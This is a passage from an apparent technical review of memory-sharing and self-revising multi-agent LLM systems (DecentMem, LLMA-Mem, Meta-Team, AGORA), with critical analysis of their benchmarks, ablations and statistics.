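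| Team structure | No memory | G-Memory | DecentMem | Tokens saved against G-Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 58.99 | 68.28 | 71.06 | 47% |
| DyLAN | 52.61 | 58.14 | 63.23 | 49% |
| AgentNet | 45.70 | 55.00 | 67.77 | 32% |

DecentMem had the best average in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and team structure. The paper's headline figure is a relative improvement of up to 23.8% over the best shared memory, a rise from 43.37 to 53.69 points.

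Hao and colleagues note that the lead grows as the team's way of working becomes less predictable, from AutoGen's fixed workflow to AgentNet, where agents decide whether to solve a task, split it or pass it on. They call this direct evidence that shared memory makes agents alike. But the lead may also have grown because AgentNet had the lowest score without memory, and so the most room to improve. Private memory may also suit AgentNet because the system was designed around it. In the original *AgentNet* (2025), each agent has one memory for deciding where work should go and another for doing it, and both hold only fragments of tasks in which that agent took part.

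The ablation changed how the router chooses between pools. With Qwen3-8B in AgentNet, it gave these results:

| Memory | BBH | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Always use past records | 74.27 | 26.67 |
| Always explore | 35.13 | 23.33 |
| Equal chance | 65.28 | 33.33 |
| DecentMem's router | 76.19 | 36.67 |
| G-Memory, for comparison | 62.18 | 16.67 |

On BBH, ordinary retrieval from past work gave about 95% of the benefit. The mixture helped more on AIME, where the router solved 22 problems and retrieval alone solved 16, though the set has only 60 problems. G-Memory solved 10, fewer than the 14 solved with no memory. Past examples had also hurt MAEL's performance on school mathematics.

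"Always explore" scored exactly the same as no memory in all twelve comparisons in the paper, as expected, since an agent that always explores never reads its records. The new candidates are ordinary attempts at the task. They are useful because they let the agent ignore its records when those records don't help.

The ablation has no version in which the agents share a pool. DecentMem and G-Memory differ in who can read the records, what the records contain, how the system retrieves them, whether agents sometimes ignore them, and how updates work. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

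The same goes for the amount of computation. In one printed example, both systems correctly judge an argument about cosmetics ingredients to be invalid. DecentMem gives the solver a short reminder to use only the stated premises. G-Memory searches several collections, merges what it finds, writes a list of dos and don'ts, and later updates all the collections. Most of that work comes from G-Memory's elaborate design, and a plain shared list wouldn't need it.

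### Dividing memory by level or by role

*LEGOMem* (Han, Couturier and colleagues, 2025) divides a team's memory between an orchestrator, which plans and delegates office tasks, and workers, which operate programs such as Word, Excel and email. From each successful task, the system stores the full plan for the orchestrator and separate pieces for the workers. The orchestrator might see that an earlier team had to export a spreadsheet before the email agent could send it, while the email agent sees how the file was attached.

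Han and colleagues found that the orchestrator's memory was critical for splitting up and assigning the work. Retrieving records for each separate subtask helped mainly when only the workers had memory, or when they ran on small models. This makes sense because a worker with good instructions needs less help from records of its past work. It suggests that giving each agent information at the right level of detail matters more than giving it access to memory.

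*Intrinsic Memory Agents* (Yuen, Gomez Medina and colleagues, 2025) gives each agent its own memory based on its role. The memory is a form with headings such as "domain expertise", "current position" and "proposed solution". After the agent speaks, a language model updates the form from the agent's own words. The forms keep an agent in its role during a long discussion, but they last for only one task, so nothing carries over to the next.

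On the PDDL planning games, this system earned an average reward of 0.0833, compared with 0.0601 for the best alternative and 0.0231 with no memory. It also used the most tokens. The experiment was a single run with one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and all the rewards were low.

G-Memory scored 0.0231 in that experiment, the same as no memory, although Fu and colleagues found that it usually helped. The older baselines are even less consistent across papers, because research groups rebuild them differently. In Fu and colleagues' version, MetaGPT's memory carries feedback between tasks and ChatDev's does not, while Hao and colleagues do the reverse. A result against "MetaGPT" in one paper therefore can't support a result against "MetaGPT" in the other.

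### More agents or more experience

*Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* studies how larger teams and longer memory of earlier tasks help agents, using a system called LLMA-Mem. Its agents store events, combine similar successes into procedures every few tasks, and track what each teammate is good at. The researchers used MultiAgentBench, a collection of team tasks in coding, research and databases, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the results.

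They report a task score for the quality of the work, a communication score for how well the agents planned and talked, and a combined score for learning over time. To get the combined score, they average the first two scores for each task, calculate the running average after every task, and then average those running averages. This favors early tasks so heavily that, in a sequence of 16, the first task counts for about 21% of the combined score and the last for 0.4%. Such weighting is strange for a measure of learning, because the memory is empty at the start.

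For team size, the researchers ran 16 research tasks with one, three, five and seven agents, always with memory:

| Backbone model | Task score, one agent | Task score, seven agents | Combined score, one agent | Combined score, seven agents | Growth in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.08 | 78.22 | 57.78 | 62.21 | 6.4 times |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.08 | 73.33 | 49.01 | 58.79 | 6.7 times |
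| Qwen3-next-80B | 60.95 | 75.71 | 35.59 | 55.05 | 6.2 times |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.31 | 71.67 | 53.22 | 60.98 | 5.0 times |

The combined score rose with all four models, but with three of them the quality of the work rose or fell by about one point or less. Those teams used five to seven times as many tokens.

The paper stresses that smaller teams sometimes beat larger ones. Five agents scored higher than seven with Claude (62.57 against 62.21), and three scored higher than five with Qwen3-32B (59.21 against 58.45). With 16 tasks, gaps below one point are too small to mean much. There is firmer evidence that adding agents improves the work itself only a little for the extra resources they use.

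On the full sets of 100 tasks, LLMA-Mem also raised the combined score compared with using no memory in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task type. The average gain was about 1.5 points, and the largest was 5.92, for DeepSeek on research tasks. LLMA-Mem used fewer tokens than the two other memory systems tested because it retrieves short procedures instead of long histories.

On the combined score, going from one agent to seven helped more than adding memory did. But the two experiments used different sets of tasks, and every team in the first one had memory. Researchers would have to run every team size with and without memory to find out which change helps more, and whether large teams need memory more than small ones.

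### The closest test of sharing

The same paper comes closest to a fair test of sharing. LLMA-Mem can give each agent a private store, give the whole team one shared store, or keep events private while sharing procedures. The researchers tried all three on coding tasks with Qwen3-32B and kept the rest of the system the same. They also varied how many tasks pass before private stores turn events into procedures.

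| Store | Tasks between updates to procedures | Task score | Communication score | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.24 | 44.23 | 46.74 |
| Private | 5 | 49.68 | 46.69 | 48.19 |
| Shared | 5 | 46.79 | 45.96 | 46.38 |
| Mixed | 5 | 46.52 | 40.32 | 43.42 |
| Private | 2 | 45.86 | 42.93 | 44.40 |
| Private | 10 | 47.72 | 42.36 | 45.04 |
| Private | 20 | 47.71 | 41.43 | 44.57 |

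At an interval of five tasks, private stores scored 1.8 points higher than the shared one. The shared store did slightly worse than no memory. The researchers' explanation is that coding teams divide work into planning, writing and debugging, and a record made in one role can mislead an agent in another.

There are several reasons to doubt this. Changing the interval moved the private result by three to four points, about twice the difference that sharing made. The researchers tested the shared store only at an interval of five, which was the best one for private stores. At every other interval, private stores did worse than the shared store did at five. They report no repeated runs, so we can't tell how much the scores vary by chance.

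The mixed store performed worst, which is also hard to explain. If records from other roles hurt performance, a store that shares only some of them should rank between the other two.

The one procedure printed in the paper also doesn't seem specific to a role. It comes from the private store of the second agent in a coding team, but it begins with an instruction for the first agent to create the program file before anyone discusses the plan. Every member of the team could have used that advice. The procedure had 24 successes and 22 failures.

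### An experiment that would isolate sharing

Even a careful comparison of shared and per-agent memory changes two things at once, because a shared store contains other agents' records and also more records in total. Either difference could cause a gain or a loss.

Researchers could separate these effects by collecting the records first. One team would work through a few hundred tasks and save every record with the name of the agent that wrote it. The researchers would then freeze the collection and give new tasks to teams with the same backbone model, the same roles and the same limit on the length of retrieved text. Only the records that each agent may search would differ:

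| Records an agent may search | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Its own | The baseline |
| The whole team's | The total effect of sharing |
| A random sample of the team's, as many as its own | The effect of other agents' experience in a store of the same size |
| The whole team's, with its own ranked first | Whether better ranking can reduce clutter without closing the store |

Freezing the records keeps the teams' histories from diverging, but it also prevents conflicting writes and gradual drift towards one strategy. A second phase would therefore let the stores grow. It would repeat each condition over several task orders, using the settings for merging records that work best for that condition.

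In that phase, the researchers would need to look beyond task scores and count how often a team repeats a mistake it has already recorded, and how often two agents miss the same fault. In the software team, the first count would show whether the coder had stopped writing the empty-list bug, and the second would show whether the tester was still trying inputs that the coder hadn't thought of.

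## Meta-Team and AGORA: teams that revise prompts, notes on teammates and shared rules

After a failure, each agent on a team has seen only part of what happened. The coder has the code it wrote and the tester has the inputs it tried, but neither may have enough information to explain why the team missed the bug. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that built DecentMem, describe a system called Meta-Team in *Evolve as a Team*. It has agents discuss a finished task before they can revise their own instructions, their notes on one another and the team's written rules.

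Meta-Team appeared in May 2026. In October, *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* introduced AGORA, which keeps the same cycle but varies who is on the team and who decides on changes. Meta-Team improved results on every benchmark its developers tried. In the AGORA experiments, learning often made little difference, and the largest gain came in a team where one agent took over nearly all the work.

### What the agents can rewrite

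In Meta-Team, each agent is a folder of text files. One file holds its role prompt, and another lists its backbone model and tools. The remaining files hold what it has learned: short rules that the system adds to the prompt, longer procedures called skills, and notes on its teammates. To save space, the prompt includes only the name and description of each skill, and the agent opens the full text when needed.

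The team also shares a roster of available agents and a constitution, which is a prompt that sets out common goals and rules for working together. One agent acts as chairman.

When a task ends, every agent receives the team's answer, the grader's verdict and a diagnosis of the error. The agents then go through three stages:

| Stage | What the agents examine | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
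| Individual | The agent's own record of the task | Its own rules and skills |
| Pairs | The messages that two agents exchanged | Their profiles of each other and notes on working together |
| Team | Short summaries and suggestions from every member | The roster and the constitution |

In the first stage, an agent considers what it did well, where it went wrong, what wasted effort and what it would do differently. It can ask teammates how its work affected theirs. It is instructed to write lessons that will be useful again, so it might write "check for an empty list before dividing" but not a note about line 42 of one program.

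In the second stage, only agents that exchanged messages review each other. A profile covers a teammate's reliability, strengths, weaknesses and style. For example, the tester might note that the coder's summaries leave out untested cases, and use that note to decide where to look next time. In the third stage, the chairman considers whether the team is the right size, whether anyone checked the work and where the work stalled, and then decides what to change.

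MetaGPT proposed that each agent revise its rules using only the messages it had received, but Meta-Team's agents can also question the sender.

Before saving the changes, the program checks that the roles are consistent, the tools exist, the files are formatted correctly and the change fits the budget. It doesn't test the revised team on other tasks first, so a harmful but correctly formatted rule could pass these checks.

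### A wrong answer about a slow book

Hao and colleagues illustrate the process with a question from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and other tools. A spreadsheet lists the books someone read in a year, with start and end dates. The team has to work out which book the person read most slowly, in words per day, but the spreadsheet doesn't include word counts.

The planner, which is also the chairman, asks a file analyst to count the days and a web searcher to find the word counts. For some lesser-known books, the web searcher finds only estimates and passes them on without saying that they are estimates. The correct answer is *Out of the Silent Planet*, but the estimate of its word count is too high.

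The paper doesn't give the figures, but invented ones show the effect. Suppose the book has 60,000 words and took 30 days, which is a rate of 2,000 words a day. An estimate of 90,000 words would raise the rate to 3,000, so a book with a true rate of 2,500 would look slower and the team would pick the wrong book.

After the task, the agents learn the correct answer. In the individual stage, none of them finds the cause of the error, because each step looked reasonable to the agent that took it. In the pair stage, the planner notices that the correct book should have had the lowest rate, traces the problem to a suspiciously high word count, and asks the web searcher, which confirms that the number was an estimate. Both agents record that figures from the web need a source and a level of confidence.

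The chairman then adds a rule to the constitution that agents must label every figure they find online in this way, and check uncertain ones again before using them in an important calculation. This rule is useful for many tasks besides those involving books.

The failure could still recur, although Hao and colleagues write that it "cannot recur". The rule is text in a prompt, and an agent may overlook it or fail to recognise an estimate. The planner also found the error by working backwards from the correct answer, which a team doing real work often won't have.

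The example shows why talking can be better than having each agent reflect alone. But a single analyst who read everything could also have compared the search results with the web searcher's message, so the example doesn't show that talking is better than using such an analyst. Hao and colleagues tested that comparison separately.

### Finding the mistake in a long record

They used TraceElephant, a benchmark introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and built from 220 records of failed tasks. For each record, experts marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, the earliest point at which failure became inevitable.

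The decisive step may come after the first mistake. If the coder forgets to handle empty lists but the tester's job is to try unusual inputs, the team can still recover. If the tester then approves the program without trying an empty list, the failure is the tester's.

Even experts disagree about such cases. Before they discussed the uncertain records, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Automated methods do much worse on the step. In Chen and colleagues' own tests, a model that could search the complete record and was given the correct answer to the task identified the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. Letting it rerun parts of the task raised its accuracy on the step to 33.3%.

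Hao and colleagues compared three ways of analysing these records, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6:

- **One analyst** reads the full record and names an agent and a step.
- **Isolated analysts** each read one agent's part. Each says whether that agent made the decisive mistake, at which step and with what confidence. The most confident accusation wins.
- **Analysts exchanging findings** also start with one agent's part each, but they post summaries, read the others' summaries, look at their own part again and vote.

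Each vote has a weight:

$$w = c\,(1 + r)$$

Here $c$ is the analyst's confidence, from 0 to 1. The value of $r$ is 1 if the analyst disputes the overall verdict and cites evidence from its own part of the record, and 0 otherwise. An analyst with a confidence of 0.6 and such evidence has a weight of 1.2, so it outvotes one with a confidence of 0.9 and no counter-evidence.

The analysts who exchanged findings did best on both the 106 records of up to 128,000 tokens and the 114 longer ones. The single analyst did better than the isolated analysts on the shorter records but worse on the longer ones, where its accuracy fell sharply even though every record fit in the model's context window.

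A simple model explains how this could happen. Let $S$ be the number of clues inside individual agents' records, with $s_i$ of them in agent $i$'s record, and let $B$ be the number that appear only when someone compares records. An analyst who reads a text of length $\ell$ finds a share $\rho(\ell)$ of the clues, and this share falls as the text gets longer. The three methods then find:

$$V_{\text{one}} = \rho(L)(S + B)$$

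$$V_{\text{isolated}} = \sum_i \rho(\ell_i)\, s_i$$

$$V_{\text{exchange}} = \sum_i \rho(\ell_i)\, s_i + \rho(\ell^*)\, B$$

$L$ is the length of the full record, $\ell_i$ is the length of agent $i$'s part, and $\ell^*$ is the length of the longest part plus a teammate's summary. Suppose there are six clues that each sit within a single part and four that span more than one part. Analysts find 90% of the clues in a single part, and 85% when they also read a summary. They find 80% of the clues in the full record if it is short and 50% if it is long.

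| Method | Clues found, short record | Clues found, long record |
|---|---|---|
| One analyst | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Isolated analysts | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Analysts exchanging findings | 8.8 | 8.8 |

The third method does best partly because of an assumption in the model that a brief summary will include clues about the links between agents. But the web searcher left the crucial word "estimate" out of its first message and could have left it out of a summary too.

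The third method's analysts also had the advantage of more computation than the isolated ones, because they made several passes. The paper doesn't explain where the "global verdict" that they could dispute came from. If it was the single analyst's answer, the third method combined both approaches instead of being an alternative to one of them.

Finally, the analysts were new copies of a model reading records of other systems' work. The experiment therefore tests how to divide up a record, and gives little evidence about whether agents judge their own mistakes well. Also, 44 of the 220 records came from SWE-Agent, a single-agent system whose planning and tool-use modules the benchmark treats as separate agents.

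### Results with Claude Sonnet 4.6

The main experiment covered six benchmarks, some split into two parts. For each part, the team learned on 16 to 20 tasks. The researchers then froze its prompts, notes and rules and tested the team three times on other tasks.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent | Unrevised team | Meta-Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, Ansible | Changes to server-management software | 44.7 | 40.8 | 53.9 |
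| SWE-bench Pro, qutebrowser | Changes to a web browser | 62.7 | 61.0 | 66.2 |
| BeyondSWE, DepMigrate | Adapting a program to changed libraries | 43.5 | 37.6 | 45.6 |
| BeyondSWE, CrossRepo | Fixes that draw on other projects | 41.7 | 40.4 | 43.3 |
| LOCA-Bench | Office tasks with large amounts of data | 78.3 | 82.1 | 87.9 |
| GAIA | Questions that need web searches | 70.0 | 74.7 | 77.3 |
| LoCoBench, features | Additions to large programs | 64.5 | 57.6 | 67.1 |
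| LoCoBench, refactoring | Reorganising large programs | 62.0 | 60.9 | 67.0 |
| ResearchRubrics | Open-ended research reports | 43.9 | 49.5 | 55.8 |
| Average | | 56.8 | 56.1 | 62.7 |

Before learning, the team did worse than a single agent in six of the nine rows. Some of Meta-Team's gain therefore came from repairing a poor initial design. On DepMigrate, the revised team scored 8.0 points above the unrevised team but only 2.1 above the single agent, and the second margin matters more to a developer choosing between one agent and a team.

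The gains over the unrevised team were statistically significant in six rows, all except qutebrowser, CrossRepo and GAIA. Hao and colleagues report no significance tests against the single agent. The best alternative, AOrchestra, averaged 57.8. It creates helper agents during each task but learns nothing between tasks.

On ResearchRubrics, the "unrevised team" was a single lead-researcher agent, so the first two scores are for two versions of an agent working alone. Meta-Team could add specialists, such as an agent to check citations, when the grades showed a persistent weakness.

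Some evidence suggests that the lessons carry over to different conditions. On LOCA-Bench, the team learned only from tasks with 96,000 tokens of material, then beat both the single agent and the unrevised team at every tested length from 16,000 to 256,000 tokens, though it did not have the best score at 8,000. On LoCoBench, a team that had learned from Python programs also did better than the single agent and the unrevised team on C, C++ and Java. When the researchers repeated the learning on three benchmarks with GPT-5.5, Meta-Team again had the highest scores.

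Learning with Meta-Team cost $348 in model fees across all the benchmarks, about half of it for the discussions and revisions. Learning with MASFly, an earlier system in which one analyst reviews the team's record, cost $268. Testing Meta-Team cost $2,790, far more than either.

### Which revisions helped

The researchers also changed how Meta-Team analysed its experience and removed each stage in turn. They did this on the Ansible tasks and ResearchRubrics.

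| Version | Ansible | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|
| No revisions | 40.8 | 49.5 |
| One analyst reads the full record | 49.8 | 52.9 |
| Isolated analysts | 44.5 | 51.0 |
| Full Meta-Team | 53.9 | 55.8 |
| No individual revisions | 48.5 | 47.9 |
| No notes on teammates | 50.7 | 54.4 |
| No revisions to the team | 51.9 | 52.1 |

A single analyst achieved more than two-thirds of the full gain on Ansible and just over half on ResearchRubrics. So discussion helped, but most of the benefit on Ansible came from having a capable model read the record and revise the team.

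The single-analyst version of Meta-Team also scored well above MASFly on Ansible (49.8 to 43.4). MASFly uses a single analyst too, so much of the gap must come from how it collects experience or revises a team. Meta-Team's lead over MASFly is therefore poor evidence that discussion helps. Comparing the full Meta-Team with its single-analyst version gives better evidence.

Individual revisions mattered most on both benchmarks. Without them, the team scored lower on ResearchRubrics than it had before learning, so notes on teammates and changes to the constitution did not help there by themselves. Notes on teammates were more useful for Ansible, where a planner, a developer and a reviewer had to pass precise information to one another.

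The smaller differences may be chance, because the same learning process can produce different teams. To measure this, Hao and colleagues ran it three times from the beginning:

| Benchmark | Unrevised team | Meta-Team | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, Ansible | 42.7 ± 1.8 | 53.1 ± 1.6 | 10.4 |
| ResearchRubrics | 49.3 ± 2.1 | 53.7 ± 1.5 | 4.4 |
| GAIA2-mini (tasks in simulated apps) | 43.8 ± 1.9 | 46.9 ± 2.4 | 3.1 |

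The number after each ± is a standard deviation. For Meta-Team, it includes variation between learning runs. The unrevised team doesn't learn, so its figure reflects only variation between tests. The gains were smaller than the main experiment's 13.1 points on Ansible and 6.3 on ResearchRubrics, but the Ansible result is still convincing. Removing notes on teammates lowered the ResearchRubrics score by only 1.4 points, less than one standard deviation between learning runs, so it is unclear whether the notes helped on that benchmark.

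### AGORA: one learning cycle under different rules

Meta-Team has one fixed way of making decisions. AGORA's developers suspected that the way a team makes decisions affects its results, because people with the same abilities can achieve different things in different groups. They kept the three stages and varied the team's composition, its decision rules and how individual agents learn.

They used two models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 (weak) and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (strong). A team could have only weak agents, only strong agents, or a mixture with the strong model in one important role. On GAIA, that role was the web searcher. The researchers then compared four arrangements:

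| Arrangement | Notes on teammates | Who proposes changes to the team | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Every agent | Nobody; the system accepts all proposals for testing |
| Collaboration | Yes, after teammates review them | Every agent | The team drops a proposal if more reviews oppose than support it |
| Conformity | Yes, without review; agents tend to accept one another's accounts | Chairman | Chairman |
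| Competition | Yes, after review, but agents share little and see comparative scores | Chairman | Chairman, after reading reviews |

Under competition, the agent with the highest score becomes the next chairman. In every arrangement, a team may make at most two changes to its roster and two groups of edits per round. In early trials without this limit, teams that began with six roles grew to as many as 17.

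Individual agents learned in one of three ways, including Meta-Team's method and SkillOpt. Under Meta-Team's method, an agent edits its own prompt and skills after each task in a single batch of 17 or 20 tasks. Under SkillOpt, the strong model reads graded records after each of four batches and drafts a new skill document for each role.

MemRL, the third method, also runs for four batches. It stores past attempts in a separate memory bank for each role and gives each record a value $Q$. When an agent retrieves a record, the outcome of the task changes that value:

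$$Q \leftarrow 0.7\,Q + 0.3\,r$$

The reward $r$ is 1 for success and −1 for failure. A record with a value of 0.2 rises to 0.44 after a success or falls to −0.16 after a failure. The system uses this value and similarity to choose up to five records for the next task, much as MAEL does.

Combining three team compositions, three learning methods and three benchmarks gives 27 settings for each arrangement. The benchmarks were GAIA, LoCoBench and OfficeQA Pro, which requires calculations from long financial documents.

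### A gate that stops only clear losses

AGORA checks each revision on held-out problems, which Meta-Team does not do. After each round, the current team and the revised team attempt the same 20 problems, none of which appear in the final test. The system undoes the revision only if the revised team does clearly worse.

Suppose the current team solves 10 of the 20. If the revised team were no better or worse, it would have an even chance on each problem, and the number it solves, $X$, would follow a binomial distribution:

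$$P(X \le 9) \approx 0.41, \qquad P(X \le 8) = \sum_{k=0}^{8} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.5^{20} \approx 0.25$$

AGORA reverses the revision when this probability is 0.3 or less, which means a score of 8 or lower. At the more usual threshold of 0.05, the revised team could score as low as 6 and still keep its changes.

The researchers chose a loose threshold because the results are noisy. Running the same team again changed the outcome on about a third of the problems. But with only 20 problems, the gate would still often reject harmless revisions and keep harmful ones. For a team with a true success rate of 50%, it would reject a quarter of revisions that made no difference. If a revision lowered the true rate to 40%, the team would still score 9 or more, and keep the revision, about 40% of the time.

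Small losses can also add up, because each round compares the new team with the latest one instead of the original. A team could go from 10 correct answers to 9, then 8, 7 and 6 over four rounds without triggering the gate.

SkillOpt uses the same kind of test in the opposite direction for individual skills. If an agent gets 10 out of 20 answers correct with its current skill document, it must get at least 12 correct with a new one. AGORA therefore requires evidence of improvement before a team changes a skill, but not before it changes its own organisation.

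### When learning raised the score

Without a social structure, learning usually changed little. In 23 of the 27 settings it added at most 4.3 points, and in 11 of those it lowered the score. In the other four, where every agent used the strong model, it added 13.8 to 16.7 points. In 17 settings, the team did worse than one strong agent that had learned alone by the same method.

The headline finding is more positive, with the best of the other three arrangements beating learning without one in 24 of the 27 settings. But the researchers used the test scores to pick the best arrangement for each setting. If all four were equally good, one of the three would still come out ahead by luck in about 20 settings.

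Averaging the paper's scores gives a better idea of what a developer could expect from choosing one arrangement in advance. Each number below is the change from a team's score before learning, averaged over nine settings for each learning method.

| Arrangement | Meta-Team's method | SkillOpt | MemRL | All methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.9 | +2.7 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Collaboration | +3.5 | +5.2 | +0.8 | +3.2 |
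| Conformity | +2.4 | +2.5 | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| Competition | +0.1 | +4.0 | +2.8 | +2.3 |
| Best of the last three, chosen afterwards | +6.8 | +8.9 | +6.1 | +7.3 |

Picking the best option after seeing the results makes the benefit look more than twice as large. Collaboration has the best average, while competition produces both large gains and large losses. Under Meta-Team's method, competition raised the mixed team's GAIA score by 15 points but lowered the all-weak team's LoCoBench score from 52.9 to 22.6.

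In a task-by-task comparison, the best arrangement was significantly better than no arrangement in seven of the 27 settings. The researchers acknowledge that choosing the best arrangement after seeing the results makes these tests too favourable. Decision rules therefore seem to matter in some teams, but no rule was reliably best.

### The strongest member takes charge

The mixed team with SkillOpt and competition scored highest on GAIA, answering 74.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 49.2% for a strong agent that had learned alone.

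This team began with a weak planner as chairman. The planner had no search tools, so it passed instructions to the strong web searcher, collected the findings and sent them to another weak agent for formatting. After the first round, the web searcher became chairman through competition and stopped using most of the other agents.

| Version on GAIA | Chairman | Agents used per task | Model calls per task | Score |
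|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strong agent, before learning | – | 1.00 | 22.6 | 51.7 |
| Mixed team, before learning | Weak planner | 2.76 | 46.8 | 48.3 |
| SkillOpt, no social structure | Weak planner | 2.97 | 39.6 | 51.7 |
| SkillOpt, competition | Strong web searcher | 1.38 | 19.4 | 74.2 |
| Meta-Team's method, competition | Strong web searcher | 1.01 | 17.0 | 63.3 |
| MemRL, competition | Weak planner | 2.98 | 40.0 | 50.8 |

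The score rose when the strong model led the team but stayed near its old level when the weak planner remained. The best versions also used fewer than half as many model calls as the original team.

Similarly, in a team of only strong agents on LoCoBench, with SkillOpt and conformity, the chairman wrote a rule that the planner should write the program itself, and removed the developer within two rounds. The planner then worked alone and scored 87.2, compared with 63.0 for the original team and 74.4 for a strong agent that had learned alone.

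Teammates remained useful when they saved time. In the mixed team on LoCoBench, weak agents read different parts of a large program for a strong developer agent. Even before learning, the team scored 80.5, compared with 73.1 for the strong agent alone, and ran out of time less than half as often. After learning, the team still used four or five agents.

### Did the leader learn from its team?

A single strong agent scored about 50% on GAIA, with or without learning. The web searcher scored 74.2% while working nearly alone, so something in its prompts or the team's rules must have helped. The AGORA paper concludes that the searcher had learned from its teammates and no longer needed them.

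They compared the two agents on the same 120 attempts, three at each of 40 questions. The web searcher succeeded on 35 attempts where the lone agent failed, and the reverse happened on five. Two of the web searcher's four new skill documents had passed their gate, and none of the lone agent's four had.

Agents working alone can't by itself explain such results. With MemRL and conformity, the all-strong team on LoCoBench also shifted to little more than one active agent per task, but its score fell from 63.0 to 56.2.

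Learning from teammates is a reasonable explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The web searcher's team could revise its role prompt and constitution, while the lone agent could change only its skills. A useful new rule might have come from reading about the failures, without a teammate's help. To check, researchers would have to allow a lone agent the same kinds of revision and as many attempts. They could also delete the notes on teammates and see whether the leader's score falls.

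Competition also had a weak basis for choosing a leader. For SkillOpt and Meta-Team's method, an agent's score was the team's success rate on tasks the agent took part in. The web searcher was a good choice as chairman of the best GAIA team, but it scored only slightly higher than the runner-up, with 9 successes in 16 tasks against 10 in 20.

In a GAIA team made up only of strong agents and using Meta-Team's method, the file analyst became chairman after taking part in one task, which the team happened to solve. The team then scored 43.3, compared with 61.7 without a social structure. Of the 12 changes of chairman under these two learning methods, five were based on three or fewer tasks. On OfficeQA Pro, a weak agent took charge of the mixed team through competition, and the team scored 15.1 with SkillOpt, compared with 21.5 without a social structure.

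The rule could also lead to bad choices with other models. With Gemma 4 models on GAIA, competition in the mixed team promoted a weak agent instead of the strong web searcher, and the team scored 32.5, compared with 37.5 without a social structure. With Mistral models on LoCoBench, competition lowered the mixed team's score from 78.5 to 61.6.

Another experiment does support the main idea. When the weak agents ran on a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, the mixed GAIA team scored almost zero in 11 of 12 combinations of arrangement and learning method, largely because its weak chairman couldn't coordinate the work. In the remaining combination, the strong web searcher eventually became chairman and the team scored 65.8, so a strong agent is evidently of little use when a weak one controls access to the task.

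### Comparing Meta-Team with AGORA

The two papers' scores are not directly comparable. Meta-Team ran mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is far more capable than either of AGORA's main models. Meta-Team used 100 GAIA questions, some with attached files, while AGORA used 40 without attachments. On LoCoBench, Meta-Team reports an average quality score, while AGORA reports the share of programs that reach a pass mark.

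AGORA provides a partial check on Meta-Team's method with weaker models. Conformity is closest to Meta-Team's rule that the chairman decides alone, and under it the method added an average of 2.4 points. But conformity tells agents not to challenge one another, and Meta-Team depends on such challenges. Under collaboration, which encourages challenges but takes the decision away from the chairman, the method added 3.5 points. Both gains are smaller than the 6.6 points that Hao and colleagues report.

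One possible reason is that agents under Meta-Team's method revise themselves with their own model, so a weak agent may write weak lessons. Another is that AGORA's prompt for the individual stage forbids messages to teammates, whereas Hao and colleagues describe agents asking for evidence at that stage.

Time limits may explain part of the disagreement about team size. AGORA stopped every task after 900 seconds, counted unfinished tasks as failures, and ran up to six tasks on the same processors. Its developers acknowledge that a larger team could slow itself down and run out of time. Meta-Team had up to 3,200 seconds on LOCA-Bench, where it learned to add two workers. Restricting that six-agent team to two lowered its average score by 3.6 points, but the full team cost about 30% more to run. Extra agents are more likely to help when a task has a lot of material to divide and enough time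 to coordinate.

The papers also differ in how well they account for chance. Hao and colleagues repeated the whole learning process on three benchmarks. AGORA ran it only once for each condition because of the cost, then tested each finished team three times. The ± 3.8 points reported for the 74.2% score therefore cover only variation between tests of one finished team. A second learning run might leave the weak planner in charge, and the same team's highest score under that planner was 62.5%.

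## How errors in stored experience spread to later tasks

A language model that sees a similar earlier case tends to copy what the earlier agent did. This is why stored experience can help a team, but it also leads agents to copy bad solutions. The system may then store the copy, and later agents can copy it too.

### One wrong record over three tasks

Suppose the coder fixes the crash in the ratings program by returning an average of 0 whenever the list is empty. The program now runs, so the tester approves the fix and the team stores it as a success. But a product with no ratings now appears to have the lowest rating in the shop.

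Next, the team writes the delivery-time program. The system retrieves the ratings record because the requests are similar, and the coder copies the 0. A courier with no deliveries now has an average time of zero minutes. This program runs too, and the team stores it.

The third task is to rank couriers by speed. The system retrieves both records, which agree, and the new program puts couriers who have never delivered anything at the top. If someone traces the mistake to the ratings record and deletes that record, the delivery record still contains the 0.

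Researchers have tried to break this chain in several places:

| What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The team stores a bad solution | Check solutions before storing them |
| A harmful record stays in use | Delete records that lead to poor results |
| A general lesson outlives the bad record behind it | Keep the records and discard the lessons |
| A good record doesn't fit the new task | Adapt the record, or check the result of using it |

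An agent that follows bad advice from memory often fails to recover within the same task. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) compared helpful and conflicting memories on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. Both kinds soon led agents away from the steps they took without memory. By step 14, agents had returned to those steps in 27–42% of the runs that had diverged with helpful memories, compared with 7–15% of those that had diverged with conflicting ones.

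### Similar requests, similar answers

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, call this copying experience-following. They studied it in three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini as the backbone model:

| Agent | Job | Test tasks | Starting records | Records retrieved per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | Writes code to answer questions about hospital records | 2,392 | 100 | 4 |
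| AgentDriver | Predicts a safe path for a car | 2,000 | 180 | 1 |
| CIC-IoT Agent | Identifies attacks on connected devices from network data | 1,200 | 100 | 3 |

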